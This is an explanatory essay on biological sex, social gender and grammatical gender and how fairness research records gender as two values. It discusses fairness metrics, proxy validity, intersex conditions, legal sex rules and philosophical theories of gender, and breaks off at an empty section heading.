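# Social gender, grammatical gender and biological sex, and what goes wrong when fairness research records gender as two values

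## Why fairness research needs a gender variable

"Gender" can mean a person's biological sex, the gender a person lives as and others treat them as, or the class into which a language sorts a word, as German does with its masculine, feminine and neuter nouns. Algorithmic fairness research tests whether automated systems, such as search engines, hiring software and chatbots, treat groups of people equally, and it studies gender more than any other characteristic. To run such a test, a researcher has to record each person's gender in a column of a data table, which usually allows only two values.

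Some researchers record gender as two values even though they do not believe it has only two. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *taz2024full*, describe gender as a social construct that is "non-binary, flexible" and shaped both by individuals and by the people who perceive them. They then sort the people in 1.8 million German newspaper articles by whether the articles mostly call them "she" or "he". In *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025), the same group calls social gender "fluid, contextual" but restricts the analysis to two categories. Their study of German professors, *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), does the same.

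How studies record gender matters all the more because so many of them examine gender bias. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from ten years of leading conferences. Of these, 151 covered gender bias and 57 covered race or ethnicity, the next most common subject. Others share the German group's unease. Two papers on language models from October 2026 also use binary coding, which records gender as exactly two values, and list it among their limitations.

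Researchers give practical reasons for recording gender as two values. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use two labels for "measurement convenience", because they need enough cases in each group to compute a rate and their datasets have enough for only two labels. They add that none of the numbers they report include non-binary or transgender people. (A non-binary person is one whose own sense of their gender is neither simply man nor simply woman.) *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses two values because its benchmark, the official US employment figures, counts workers only as men or women. To judge such reasons, readers need to know what a fairness study computes and at which step the two values enter the calculation.

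### Testing a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses software that reads applications and recommends whom to interview. To find out whether the software treats women and men alike, a researcher needs its recommendation for each applicant and the applicant's gender. The software supplies the recommendation, but the researcher has to get the gender from another source.

One way around this is to make up applicants by changing the name on a résumé. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) repeatedly gave several language models 120 real, anonymous résumés, changing only the name. They used the 25 most common female and 25 most common male names from the US Census Bureau. Each model played a hiring manager and separately rated the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire, and set the pay. Because only the name changed, any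 systematic difference in the answers comes from the model's reaction to it. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, yet most models offered women less money. The models date from around 2023, so the figures don't describe those now in use, but researchers still use the design. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies it to 48,048 pairs of male-named and female-named profiles.

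Gerszberg and colleagues also ran a version with three gender values, writing "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each of 25 gender-neutral names. The models generally rated the they/them candidates the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them relative to men. Gerszberg's team suspects that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns. The researchers could include a third value because they wrote the applications themselves and could make all three groups the same size, which someone auditing a firm's real applicants cannot do.

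In either design, gender becomes a protected attribute (some papers write "sensitive attribute"), meaning a characteristic that has been a basis for unjustified disadvantage, so the researcher compares outcomes across its values. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) write it as a variable $A$ whose values divide the population into groups that do not overlap, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Protected categories in United States law include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. The legal term is "sex", but fairness papers often label what looks like the same column "gender".

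Fairness research needs a gender variable because deleting gender from the data leaves software able to discriminate by it and researchers unable to notice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss deletion under the name "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features reveal the deleted one. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a visit to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing a person's gender, but a whole browsing history full of them is enough for a good guess. On a résumé, a single line about a women's college would be enough. This is a strong argument for having a gender variable, but it does not settle how many values the variable should have.

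### Two ways of comparing groups

A fairness metric is a number that compares how an algorithm treats groups. Write $\hat Y=1$ when the software recommends an applicant and $\hat Y=0$ when it does not, and let $A=0$ stand for women and $A=1$ for men. Demographic parity holds when the software selects the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability of a recommendation given that the applicant is a woman. The corresponding metric is the gap between the two sides.

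Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, also takes account of whether the applicant is in fact suitable. Write $Y=1$ for suitable and $Y=0$ for unsuitable. The condition is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For $y=1$, this means that suitable women and suitable men have the same chance of being recommended (the true positive rate). For $y=0$, it means that unsuitable women and unsuitable men have the same chance of being wrongly recommended (the false positive rate).

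Software can satisfy equalised odds and fail demographic parity, or the reverse. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are suitable. The software recommends 75% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones, whatever their gender. That makes 30 + 6 = 36 women and 45 + 4 = 49 men, so equalised odds holds but demographic parity fails by 13 percentage points. If the software instead recommends only 33 of the suitable men and 3 of the unsuitable ones, it selects 36 people from each group and demographic parity holds. But a suitable man's chance of being recommended is then 55%, while a suitable woman's is still 75%. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it lets a firm choose well in one group and badly in the other as long as the selection rates match.

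Auditors set pass marks for these quantities. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, the main metric is the difference between the shares of female and male patients whom a model puts in the two most urgent levels. In this audit, a difference below 0.05 is acceptable and one above 0.20 is unacceptable. Its equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates.

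Neither condition requires two groups. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds for attributes with any number of values, but concentrate on the binary case because, in their view, it already contains the main difficulties. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *FAIRMETRICS*, present an R package that accepts only a two-valued protected attribute. They call this standard practice and give as one reason that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate group fairness with more than two categories. With three groups there are three gaps instead of one, and somebody has to decide whether to report the largest, the average or all of them. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, also work with two groups. Their method assumes enough data in every group, which is often harder to achieve for a small minority.

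### From a concept to a column

Both formulas assume that each person already has a value of $A$. Assigning that value is a separate step, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for it to the fairness literature. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly. The paper's simplest example is socioeconomic status, which a researcher cannot see, although related things such as income are observable. A measurement model is the set of assumptions that links the construct to what can be observed, and operationalisation is the whole procedure that turns the construct into a recorded variable. A proxy is something observable that the researcher uses in place of the thing to be measured.

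A researcher who uses recorded income $\hat i$ as a proxy for status $s$ assumes that status equals true income, $s=i$, and that recorded income equals true income, $\hat i=i$. The first assumption fails for an artist with significant wealth and low earnings, whose status is higher than their income suggests. The second could fail under the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured income over rolling one-month periods. It could count two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as a single month's income of £2,000.

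The hiring study has the same structure. The concept is the applicant's gender and the proxy is a first name. Using this proxy assumes that readers take "Emily" for a woman, and that the applicant is of the gender readers take her to have. A column headed "gender" hides both assumptions. The second fails for a man whose documents still carry the girl's name his parents gave him. The discrimination under study can also affect which names applicants use. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a finding that 19% of job applicants have changed their names, mainly out of concern about discrimination.

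Construct validity is whether the recorded variable captures the concept. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, to be supported with evidence and argument, and divide it into seven aspects, two of which matter most for gender. Content validity is whether the variable covers the whole concept. Where people disagree about the concept itself, Jacobs and Wallach want researchers at least to state which understanding the variable stands for. Discriminant validity is whether the variable measures the concept without also picking up something else. First names carry race as well as gender, so *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compares male with female names only within the same racial group.

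Measures with poor validity can do damage. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the model picked for extra help were Black. The outcome $Y$ in equalised odds can have poor validity, just as $A$ can. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by past salary, and so treats existing pay gaps as differences in merit.

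Whether a proxy is good depends on the concept it stands for, a point that papers on gender seem to skip more often than any other. In a study of how a language model reacts to an applicant, the relevant concept is perceived gender, the gender that others take a person to have. A common first name is a decent proxy for that, but a much weaker one for the applicant's own sense of their gender. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) states explicitly that its variable is the gender (girl, boy or non-binary) that a model attributes to an imagined child from a piece of writing, and it makes no claim about sex. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) is an example of a poor match between proxy and concept. It calls its two-valued attribute "sex", since "gender" might suggest social identity, but bases it on ten perceived facial attributes.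 A face in a photograph shows how a person looks to others, which is much closer to perceived gender than to anything biological. The paper concedes that a binary label cannot fully represent such features.

### Three notions and one person

Researchers need separate words for sex, social gender and linguistic gender so they can state which one a column records. Sex is the biological classification of bodies as male or female by chromosomes, gonads (ovaries and testes), gametes (egg and sperm cells) and anatomy. Social gender covers gender roles, expression and identity, and how others classify a person's gender. Linguistic gender is the gender that a language marks on its words or ascribes to people through them, as English does with "she" and "mother".

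Sex assigned at birth is the sex recorded for a newborn, usually from visible anatomy. Intersex people have sex characteristics that do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. It matches the sex assigned at birth for cis people and differs from it for trans people. By this definition, non-binary people are generally trans too, though not all of them call themselves trans.

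Social gender, grammatical gender and biological sex can differ, though they usually match, which is why one column so often seems to be enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of trans and non-binary software engineering students, lists its participants' gender identity, pronouns and gender expression in separate columns. The seventh participant is non-binary, uses the pronouns he/him and has a feminine expression. The table does not give his sex, but if his birth certificate has the usual "male" or "female", that entry does not match his gender identity, and his pronouns are masculine whichever is listed. A researcher who codes him by pronoun will record a man, and one who works from a photograph may well record a woman. One who asks him will learn that he is non-binary, which a two-valued column cannot record.

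## Biological sex

The sex on a birth certificate is usually based on the appearance of the newborn's genitals, but doctors and biologists also use other criteria. Females typically have XX chromosomes and ovaries that produce eggs, and males typically have XY chromosomes and testes that produce sperm. The sexes also differ in hormones, especially testosterone levels, and in anatomy, including the womb, the genitals and traits that appear at puberty, such as breasts and beards.

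For most people all of these criteria match, because one leads to the next. The Y chromosome normally carries a gene called SRY. In an embryo that has SRY, testes form and make testosterone, which shapes male anatomy. Without SRY, ovaries and female anatomy normally develop. When one of these steps fails, the later criteria can differ from the earlier ones.

People with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome have XY chromosomes and testes inside the body, but their cells cannot respond to the testosterone the testes make. They are born with female genitals and usually grow up as girls. They have no womb, and often nobody suspects the condition until their periods fail to start. They often identify as women, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 article on Western ideas of sex (not the study of software engineering students with the same title).

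The SRY gene can also move to an X chromosome, as DW's *Why sex and gender aren't binary issues* explains, and testes can then grow in a person with two X chromosomes. This is called XX testicular syndrome. Men with the syndrome make no sperm because they lack the Y chromosome, which carries other genes needed for sperm production.

| Criterion | Complete androgen insensitivity | XX testicular syndrome |
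|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | XY | XX |
| Gonads | testes | testes |
| Gametes | normally none | none |
| Hormones | testosterone at male levels or above, without its usual effect | testosterone often below the usual male range |
| Visible anatomy | female | usually male |
| Usual sex assigned at birth | female | male |

A woman with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome has XY chromosomes and testes, while a man with XX testicular disorder of sex development has XX chromosomes and testes. A researcher who classified them by chromosomes would record the woman as male and the man as female. A researcher who used gonads would record both as male, and one who looked for gametes would find none in either.

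### Is sex binary?

Some philosophers and biologists hold that only gametes define sex and that the other criteria are evidence of it. Valero (2023) quotes a 2018 reply to the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling in which the philosopher Alex Byrne argues that there are only two sexes because females produce large gametes, males produce small ones, and no species has a third, intermediate size.

The best reason for defining sex by gametes is that the other criteria fail outside particular groups of species. Griffiths (2021) points out in *What are biological sexes?* that crocodiles have no sex chromosomes, and that in birds the males, not the females, have two identical ones. The eastern blue groper, a fish, matures as a female at 20 to 30 cm and becomes male at around 50 cm, with the same chromosomes throughout. Biologists can tell which chromosomes are "male" only because they already know which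 animals make sperm. Griffiths therefore treats chromosomes and anatomy as operational criteria, meaning practical ways to identify an animal's sex within one species or group of species.

A trade-off offers a good explanation of why there are two sizes. A parent with limited resources can make a few large gametes, which give the offspring a better start, or many small ones, which are more likely to meet a partner because there are so many of them. A medium-sized gamete does neither job well, so natural selection tends to push the sizes apart. Janicke, Arnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy*, say that this split evolved several times independently and always ended in two size classes ("anisogamy" means having gametes of unequal size). Goymann, Brumm and Kappeler (2023) also argue that there are two sexes, and in their title they acknowledge "a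 rainbow of sex roles". Wright (2025), in *Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes*, cites them for the distinction between what causes a body to develop as male or female (a gene, or in many reptiles the temperature) and what it means to be male or female.

Supporters of the gamete definition differ on what it implies for individuals. Wright classes people by the gamete that their reproductive system has the function of producing, whether or not it succeeds. By that test, a woman with complete androgen insensitivity, whose gonads are testes, would seem to count as male. Griffiths thinks of a sex as a stage of life that an organism may never enter, and accepts that some individuals have no clear sex. Janicke and colleagues say that a human can produce only one of the two gamete types, but that a binary classification need not place every individual in one of two classes. Even Wright agrees that some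 people may be impossible to classify unambiguously. So "there are two sexes" and "everyone is either male or female" are different claims, and recording everyone as M or F depends on the second.

"Two sexes have never been enough to describe human variety", Fausto-Sterling writes in her newspaper essay *Why Sex Is Not Binary* (2018). Her example is the Tosefta, an ancient code of Jewish law, which treated people with both testes and a vagina as women for some purposes (they could not inherit property) and as men for others (they could not shave). In 1993 she counted five sexes. Others who share her view treat sex as a cluster of traits, none of them decisive, so that a person can be closer to or further from the typical male or female.

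The strongest argument for the cluster view is that doctors and registrars routinely assign a sex to people who make no gametes, so they must be relying on something else. *Is sex still binary?* (2023) uses this to argue that two kinds of gamete do not imply only two kinds of body. Scientific American's *Here's Why Human Sex Is Not Binary*, by the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes, disputes the inference from facts about gametes to conclusions about people, especially about their legal rights.

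Wright replies that the cluster view is circular, because nobody could call a trait "male-typical" without first knowing which individuals are male, and biologists know that from gametes. Janicke and colleagues add that nobody has said how to weigh the traits, such as whether XY chromosomes should count for more or less than female anatomy.

Both objections seem right against the cluster as a definition of sex for all species, but they are much weaker against it as a description of people. Once doctors know which traits usually go with producing eggs, they can check each one separately, and Wright accepts that such a description is useful in diagnosis. A doctor choosing a drug dose may want to know about a patient's hormones or body fat, and the patient's gametes are only indirect evidence of these.

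The philosopher Judith Butler went further than Fausto-Sterling, suggesting in *Gender Trouble* (1990) that sex may be as much a cultural construction as gender. Butler accepts that bodies are real, but argues that people always perceive them through categories they already have, and that social expectations affect which differences count as sex. In Butler's view these expectations, especially that people come in two complementary kinds, also affect what happens to bodies that fit neither kind. The best evidence for this is the treatment of intersex newborns. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, note that babies with ambiguous genitals often undergo immediate surgery, in which doctors alter the body to fit the category.

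In a recent journal exchange, Mahr argued that defining male and female by gametes is itself a choice shaped by history and culture. Wright (2026), in *Response to Mahr's (2026) Response to Wright's (2025)*, answered that the words are conventions, but that the difference between eggs and sperm recurs in nature whatever people call it. Griffiths makes a similar point with earthworms, which each produce both eggs and sperm and have no attitudes to gender. This is a good answer about gametes, but it doesn't address the practices by which societies assign people a sex. Griffiths does not claim that it does, and he says that the biological idea of sex is poorly suited to deciding anyone's social or legal status. Butler's argument is strongest on those practices, which, rather than gametes, produce the entries in most datasets.

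### How common is intersex?

The usual estimate, which DW attributes to the United Nations, is that 1.7% of people are intersex. It comes from a 2000 review of the medical literature by Blackless, Fausto-Sterling and colleagues. In 2002 the physician Leonard Sax applied a narrower definition of intersex to the same data and got 0.018%, almost a hundred times lower.

Blackless and colleagues counted anyone who departs from the typical male or female body in chromosomes, gonads, genitals or hormones. Sax counted only people whose chromosomes do not match their anatomy, or whose anatomy doctors cannot class as male or female. The review's own numbers, converted to cases per 100,000 births, show where the gap comes from:

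| Condition | Cases per 100,000 | Does Sax count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia | 1,500 | no |
| Klinefelter syndrome (XXY) | 92 | no |
| Turner syndrome (a single X) | 37 | no |
| Other unusual sex chromosomes | 64 | no |
| Absence of a vagina | 17 | no |
| All others, including androgen insensitivity | 18 | yes |
| Total | 1,728 | 18 |

Late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia accounts for almost nine-tenths of the higher figure. In this condition, the adrenal glands make too much of the hormones related to testosterone. This can cause acne, extra body hair or irregular periods, though some people never notice it. People with the condition have chromosomes and genitals that match.

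The 1.7% and 0.018% estimates of how many people are intersex are both valid, and which one is useful depends on the question. As an estimate of how many people a form with only "male" and "female" cannot describe, 1.7% is much too high, since most of the people it counts have late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia and nearly all of them fit one of the boxes. But 0.018% is too low an estimate of how often the box leads a doctor to a wrong guess about someone's body, because it leaves out men with Klinefelter syndrome, who often have low testosterone and are usually infertile.

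### Sex assigned at birth and legal sex

Biological sex is distinct from both social gender and grammatical gender. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sex assigned at birth, legal sex (the sex on a person's identity documents) and bodily characteristics. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity, for example, is typically assigned female at birth and legally female, but has XY chromosomes. Many intersex people have "male" or "female" on their birth certificate because, as Quaresmini and Zanotti note, nobody finds out that they are intersex until puberty or later.

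Legal sex also depends on the country and the year. In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the civil register had to offer a positive entry to people who are permanently neither male nor female. The register has included "divers" since December 2018, alongside "female", "male" and the option of no entry. At first the simple route to "divers" required a medical certificate of a variation in sex development. The Self-Determination Act, in force from 1 November 2024, replaced that with a declaration at the registry office, open to any adult after three months' notice. The coalition that took office in 2025 kept the act but agreed to evaluate it by the end of July 2026. Because the requirements changed, a person who became "divers" in 2019 probably had an intersex condition, while one who did so in 2025 may be non-binary without having one.

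On 16 April 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, meaning sex at birth. A gender recognition certificate changes a trans person's legal sex for many other purposes, but not under that act. A trans woman with a certificate can therefore be legally female under one law and male under another. The ruling is final in the British courts, though it left trans people's separate protection against discrimination in place.

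In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 20 January 2025 that recognises two sexes for federal purposes and uses the biologists' criterion to define them. Under it, a female is a person who belongs, "at conception", to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. An embryo at conception has no gonads or gametes, so an official would need a proxy, such as chromosomes or anatomy, to apply the definition. These two proxies would give opposite answers for a woman with complete androgen insensitivity. *The Double Historicity of Sex and Gender* (2025) criticises the spread of gamete definitions into law without knowledge of their limits, and this criticism seems to fit the order. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to print sex at birth on passports while a lawsuit over the policy continued.

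All this affects research that takes people's sex from official documents. A review of speech research, also titled *Beyond the Binary*, reports that Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants, had people choose male or female according to their documents, even though several countries, including Germany, allow a third entry. Hospitals also record legal sex much more consistently than other information about sex or gender. *When algorithms infer gender* (2025) cites a study of 1.5 million patients at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham. The records had a legal sex for every patient, but gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only 20%.

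### What "M" or "F" stands for

Even where bodily sex clearly matters, the recorded field can be hard to interpret. Albert and Delano (2021), in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender*, describe a bathroom scale that estimates body fat. Its app asked for a "gender" and offered two pictures, a figure in a skirt and a figure in trousers. Albert is non-binary, was assigned female at birth and had taken some steps of medical transition. When Delano switched Albert's profile from the skirt to the trousers, Albert's body fat reading fell by 10 percentage points.

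Such a scale does not measure fat. It sends a weak current through the body, and since the water in muscle and other lean tissue conducts electricity, the resistance gives a rough idea of how much lean tissue there is. An equation fitted to a group of research subjects does the rest. The maker, Withings, does not publish its equation, but Albert and Delano give one from the research literature:

$$\text{lean mass} = -4.104 + 0.518\,\frac{H^2}{R} + 0.231\,W + 0.130\,X + 4.229\,S$$

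Here $H$ is height, $R$ and $X$ are electrical measurements, $W$ is weight in kilograms, and $S$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Changing $S$ from 0 to 1 adds 4.229 kg to the estimated lean mass of the same body. For someone who weighs 70 kg, that lowers the body fat reading by 4.229 / 70, or about 6 percentage points.

Albert and Delano could not find a study behind such equations that explained how it had determined its subjects' sex. $S$ would commonly be the sex assigned at birth, which is in effect based on the look of a newborn's genitals. But $S$ is used as a proxy for things that affect muscle, such as testosterone and diet, which in some cultures differs between men and women. If a trans man has taken testosterone for years, his answer to the app's muddled question about gender may well give a better estimate than the sex on his birth certificate. Albert and Delano advise people who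 have to choose to go by their hormones, picking "male" if their testosterone is in the normal male range, and to watch the trend in their estimates rather than any single number.

Albert and Delano also consider dropping $S$, which would make the scale more inclusive but less accurate on average. The loss of accuracy may depend on the device. Oberlin, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of Sex Does Not Affect Body Composition*, found that the selected sex made no difference to the result on one professional machine, the InBody770. Accuracy is also a weak reason to keep $S$ in a bathroom scale. Albert and Delano found one study that tested a Withings model's body fat readings, and the average error was above 25%.

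Medical records raise the same difficulty with more at stake. In a second paper, *Sex trouble*, Albert and Delano (2022) use the term "sex confusion" to describe how one sex field can hold the sex assigned at birth, the sex on an updated driving licence or the sex on file with a health insurer. Of the 28 machine-learning papers on patient records that they examined, almost all used a male/female field, usually with little or no explanation of where it came from. Several models that predict a patient's risk of HIV, so that doctors can offer preventive medicine, relied heavily on an "M" in that field. One team reported that its model found no cases among women, but it counted patients without an "M" as women, and some patients marked "M" may have been trans women, who are at higher risk. The team's variable for transgender-related diagnoses does not resolve this, because such a diagnosis does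 not show whether a patient is a trans woman or a trans man.

Changing a field's label from "gender" to "sex", or the reverse, does not help much. One study of suicide risk listed "gender" among its predictors, but the hospital system that supplied the data began to record gender identity only in the year the study came out, so Albert and Delano suspect that the variable was the old sex field renamed. Deb and colleagues found similar mix-ups in the online calculators that doctors use for estimates such as stroke risk. Of 84 calculators that ask for sex or gender, 83 offer only "male" and "female", and 15 of those call the question "gender". Critics who want fairness research to record sex instead of gender would often be asking for the same two-value field.

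Albert and Delano write, "Sex is more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'." They would rather have records list what a given decision depends on, such as which organs a patient has and the patient's hormone levels. They admit that this means more work for hospitals that already struggle with data entry. They recommend that researchers who have only the old field at least document how the hospital collected it and whether the method changed over time.

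## Social gender

A medical record of a patient's hormone levels and organs, however complete, does not describe their social gender. The four aspects of social gender are gender role (what a society expects of women and of men), gender expression (how people show gender through clothes, hair, voice and manner), gender identity and perceived gender. These usually match, but any one can differ from the others in the same person, so evidence about one is often poor evidence about the rest.

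### Evidence for each aspect

Evidence about roles comes from what people expect and how they react when someone departs from it. West and Zimmerman (1987), in *Doing Gender*, retell a case from the 1940s of a woman engineer who designed an aeroplane. By custom the designer went up on the first flight, but her colleagues urged her not to take the risk. She flew anyway, then gave the customary dinner for the engineers and workmen and left after the first round of toasts, as a lady was expected to. Her colleagues' advice is evidence of a role, whatever she wore or felt. Children learn such expectations early. When a preschool aide asked a boy of four and a half whether he wanted to put on the necklace he was playing with, and suggested he could be a king, he answered that he was a boy, not a king.

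Researchers can observe gender expression directly. Psychologists have also used questionnaires. *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) describes one, the Bem Sex Role Inventory, which counts independence and athleticism as masculine and sympathy and loyalty as feminine. Such a score shows how well a person fits a stereotype. An athletic, independent woman may score as masculine, but that is no evidence that she thinks of herself as a man or that anyone takes her for one.

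The obvious way to learn someone's gender identity is to ask. Rea, in *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity*, distinguishes two reasons for accepting the answer. People may know their own gender better than others do (epistemic authority), or it may be wrong for others to contradict them, regardless of who knows better (ethical authority). A researcher who wants accurate data has to assume something like epistemic authority, but ethical authority is enough for deciding how to address participants.

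Evidence about perceived gender has to come from other people. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States how likely somebody would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given physical feature, such as a defined jawline. Of 316 descriptions, 53% were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. Raters agreed most about women and least about non-binary people. The study measured reactions to phrases, not to people, but it suggests observers have much clearer expectations of how women and men look than of how non-binary people look.

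### Gender as something people do

West and Zimmerman separate sex, sex category and gender. Sex depends on biological criteria that a society has agreed on. Sex category is the class, woman or man, that people assign one another in daily life, and is very close to perceived gender. Gender is managing one's behaviour in light of what others think fits that category.

People assign sex categories by what West and Zimmerman call an "if-can" test. If they can see someone as a woman, they do, unless there is obvious evidence against it. They almost never check the body. One child who was shown a picture of a person in a suit and tie inferred the body from the clothes, explaining that it was a man "because he has a pee-pee".

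Their main example is Agnes, whom the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had studied. Agnes grew up as a boy, began living as a woman at 17 and had surgery some years later. She had to learn deliberately what other women had learned as girls. From her fiancé's complaints about other women, she gathered that she should not insist on having her own way or offer her opinions. If she had done so, people might have found her unfeminine, but they would still have taken her for a woman. Being placed in a gender category is therefore separate from living up to its norms.

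West and Zimmerman reject the view that gender is a role, because people step in and out of roles such as nurse or student, while their sex category applies everywhere. They also deny that gender is a variable. Fairness research needs a variable, but it can work with their distinction between sex category and gender. A column can record the category in which others place a person, even if it cannot record everything that person does to stay there.

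Judith Butler's theory of performativity holds that norms already limit which acts make sense, and that repeating those acts keeps the norms alive and makes the two genders look natural. It does not claim that people choose a gender and act it out. When a midwife announces a girl, she starts a process that Butler calls "girling", which relatives, teachers and officials continue for years. Sveinsdóttir, in *The Metaphysics of Sex and Gender*, compares this to a game that everyone must enter as either a girl or a boy. As people play their assigned part better, it increasingly seems to have been theirs all along.

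Sveinsdóttir, a philosopher who now publishes as Ásta, accepts much of this but objects that it gives biology too small a role. Butler's theory does not explain why some people pass as male or female more easily than others, or why only certain pairs of people can conceive a child together. The objection seems right, though it counts more against Butler's account of sex than against Butler's account of gender.

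### Gender as a position that others assign

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, does not try to capture what people ordinarily mean by "woman". She asks which concept would best help to explain and fight injustice, and proposes that a person is a woman if three things hold:

1. People regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
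2. In her society's dominant ideology, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy a position that is in fact subordinate.
3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in her actually being subordinate in some respect, such as income or legal rights.

In the same way, a man is someone whom others privilege because of his presumed male features. The definition includes the words "observed or imagined" because it depends on what people believe about a body, even if they are wrong.

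Haslanger adds a version of her definition for particular contexts, so that a person can "function as" a woman or a man in one context but not in another. When American police treat a man as a threat because he is Black and male, being male does not benefit him, so by her definition he is not functioning as a man there. Some females would not count as women because they are not subordinate. Haslanger accepts this, and hopes that one day there will be no women in her sense.

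For Sveinsdóttir, gender is a property that other people confer. In baseball, a pitch has a definite path, but it counts as a strike because the umpire judges it to be one. Similarly, people treat someone as a woman because they think she has some further property, which varies between settings. It may be her supposed role in reproduction, how she dresses, or cooking at family gatherings. Even if they are wrong about that property, the person still gets the status. Unlike an umpire's call, the status lasts only as long as their attitude does.

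The main difficulty with this view is that it seems to make a person's gender depend on other people's opinions. Cosker-Rowland (2023), in *Recent Work on Gender Identity and Gender*, imagines Alicia, a trans woman in London in 1840 who takes herself to be a woman and knows of no community that would agree. If gender exists only relative to a setting, she is a woman only relative to communities she has never heard of. Sveinsdóttir and the philosopher Robin Dembroff reply that the gender people confer on someone can differ from the gender they ought to confer. Dembroff calls it "ontological oppression" when a society forces people into a category they do not identify with. This reply explains what is wrong with how London treats Alicia, but it does not make her belief that she is a woman true, which is presumably what she would want.

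### Identity, and two senses of "woman"

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, starts from the premise that trans women are women and asks which trans women Haslanger's definition counts as women. The definition includes a trans woman only if people think she has female bodily features and she is subordinate because of it. It therefore excludes one who tells nobody she is a woman, one whom others see as a man pretending, and one whose friends accept her as a woman without caring about her body, since their beliefs about her body play no part in how they treat her.

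Changing the definition to refer to an observed or imagined female identity, instead of a female body, would not fix it. A trans woman who has told nobody would still fall outside it, because any definition that depends on how others see a person leaves out people whose gender nobody recognizes. Jenkins therefore proposes two concepts of equal importance: gender as class, which is close to Haslanger's, and gender as identity.

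Defining a female gender identity as "a sense of oneself as a woman" is circular unless one also defines "woman". Jenkins (2018), in *Toward an account of gender identity*, compares three accounts. On the dispositional account, having a female identity means tending to act in ways that people associate with women, so a man who likes feminine clothes and hobbies would have one. On the self-identification account, it means being disposed to say that one is a woman. Jenkins prefers the norm-relevancy account, on which it means experiencing the norms for women as applying to oneself. Unlike a man with hairy legs, a woman who refuses to shave hers may still feel that she is breaking a rule meant for her.

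The norm-relevancy account implies that some people are wrong about their own identity. Jenkins discusses this objection and rejects it. In *The Role of a Lifetime*, Bell points out that trans people often respond to norms that do not match their gender. A trans man who spent his childhood learning to be a girl may still feel pressure to follow norms for women, so such feelings are an uncertain guide to identity. Self-identification has an advantage for data collection, because people can report it. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Hernandez and Bell (2025) doubt that philosophers need a substantive theory of gender identity to include trans people.

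One could also drop the social class and define gender by identity alone. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that some people with severe cognitive disabilities have no gender identity, yet the women among them are forcibly sterilised more often than the men. Cosker-Rowland answers that people can suffer for a gender that others merely assume they have. This answer works, but it relies on perceived gender to explain the harm.

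Most of this literature is about women, but Dembroff (2020) treats genderqueer, a term that overlaps with non-binary, as a "critical gender kind". Its members feel or want a gender that conflicts with the division into women and men, and because of this they help to undermine the division, for example by using neutral pronouns. This explains why "neither" can be a category of its own and not just the absence of the other two. But the definition seems too strict, because it would exclude people who keep their identity private, perhaps because their job depends on it.

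### Is "woman" a word for a sex?

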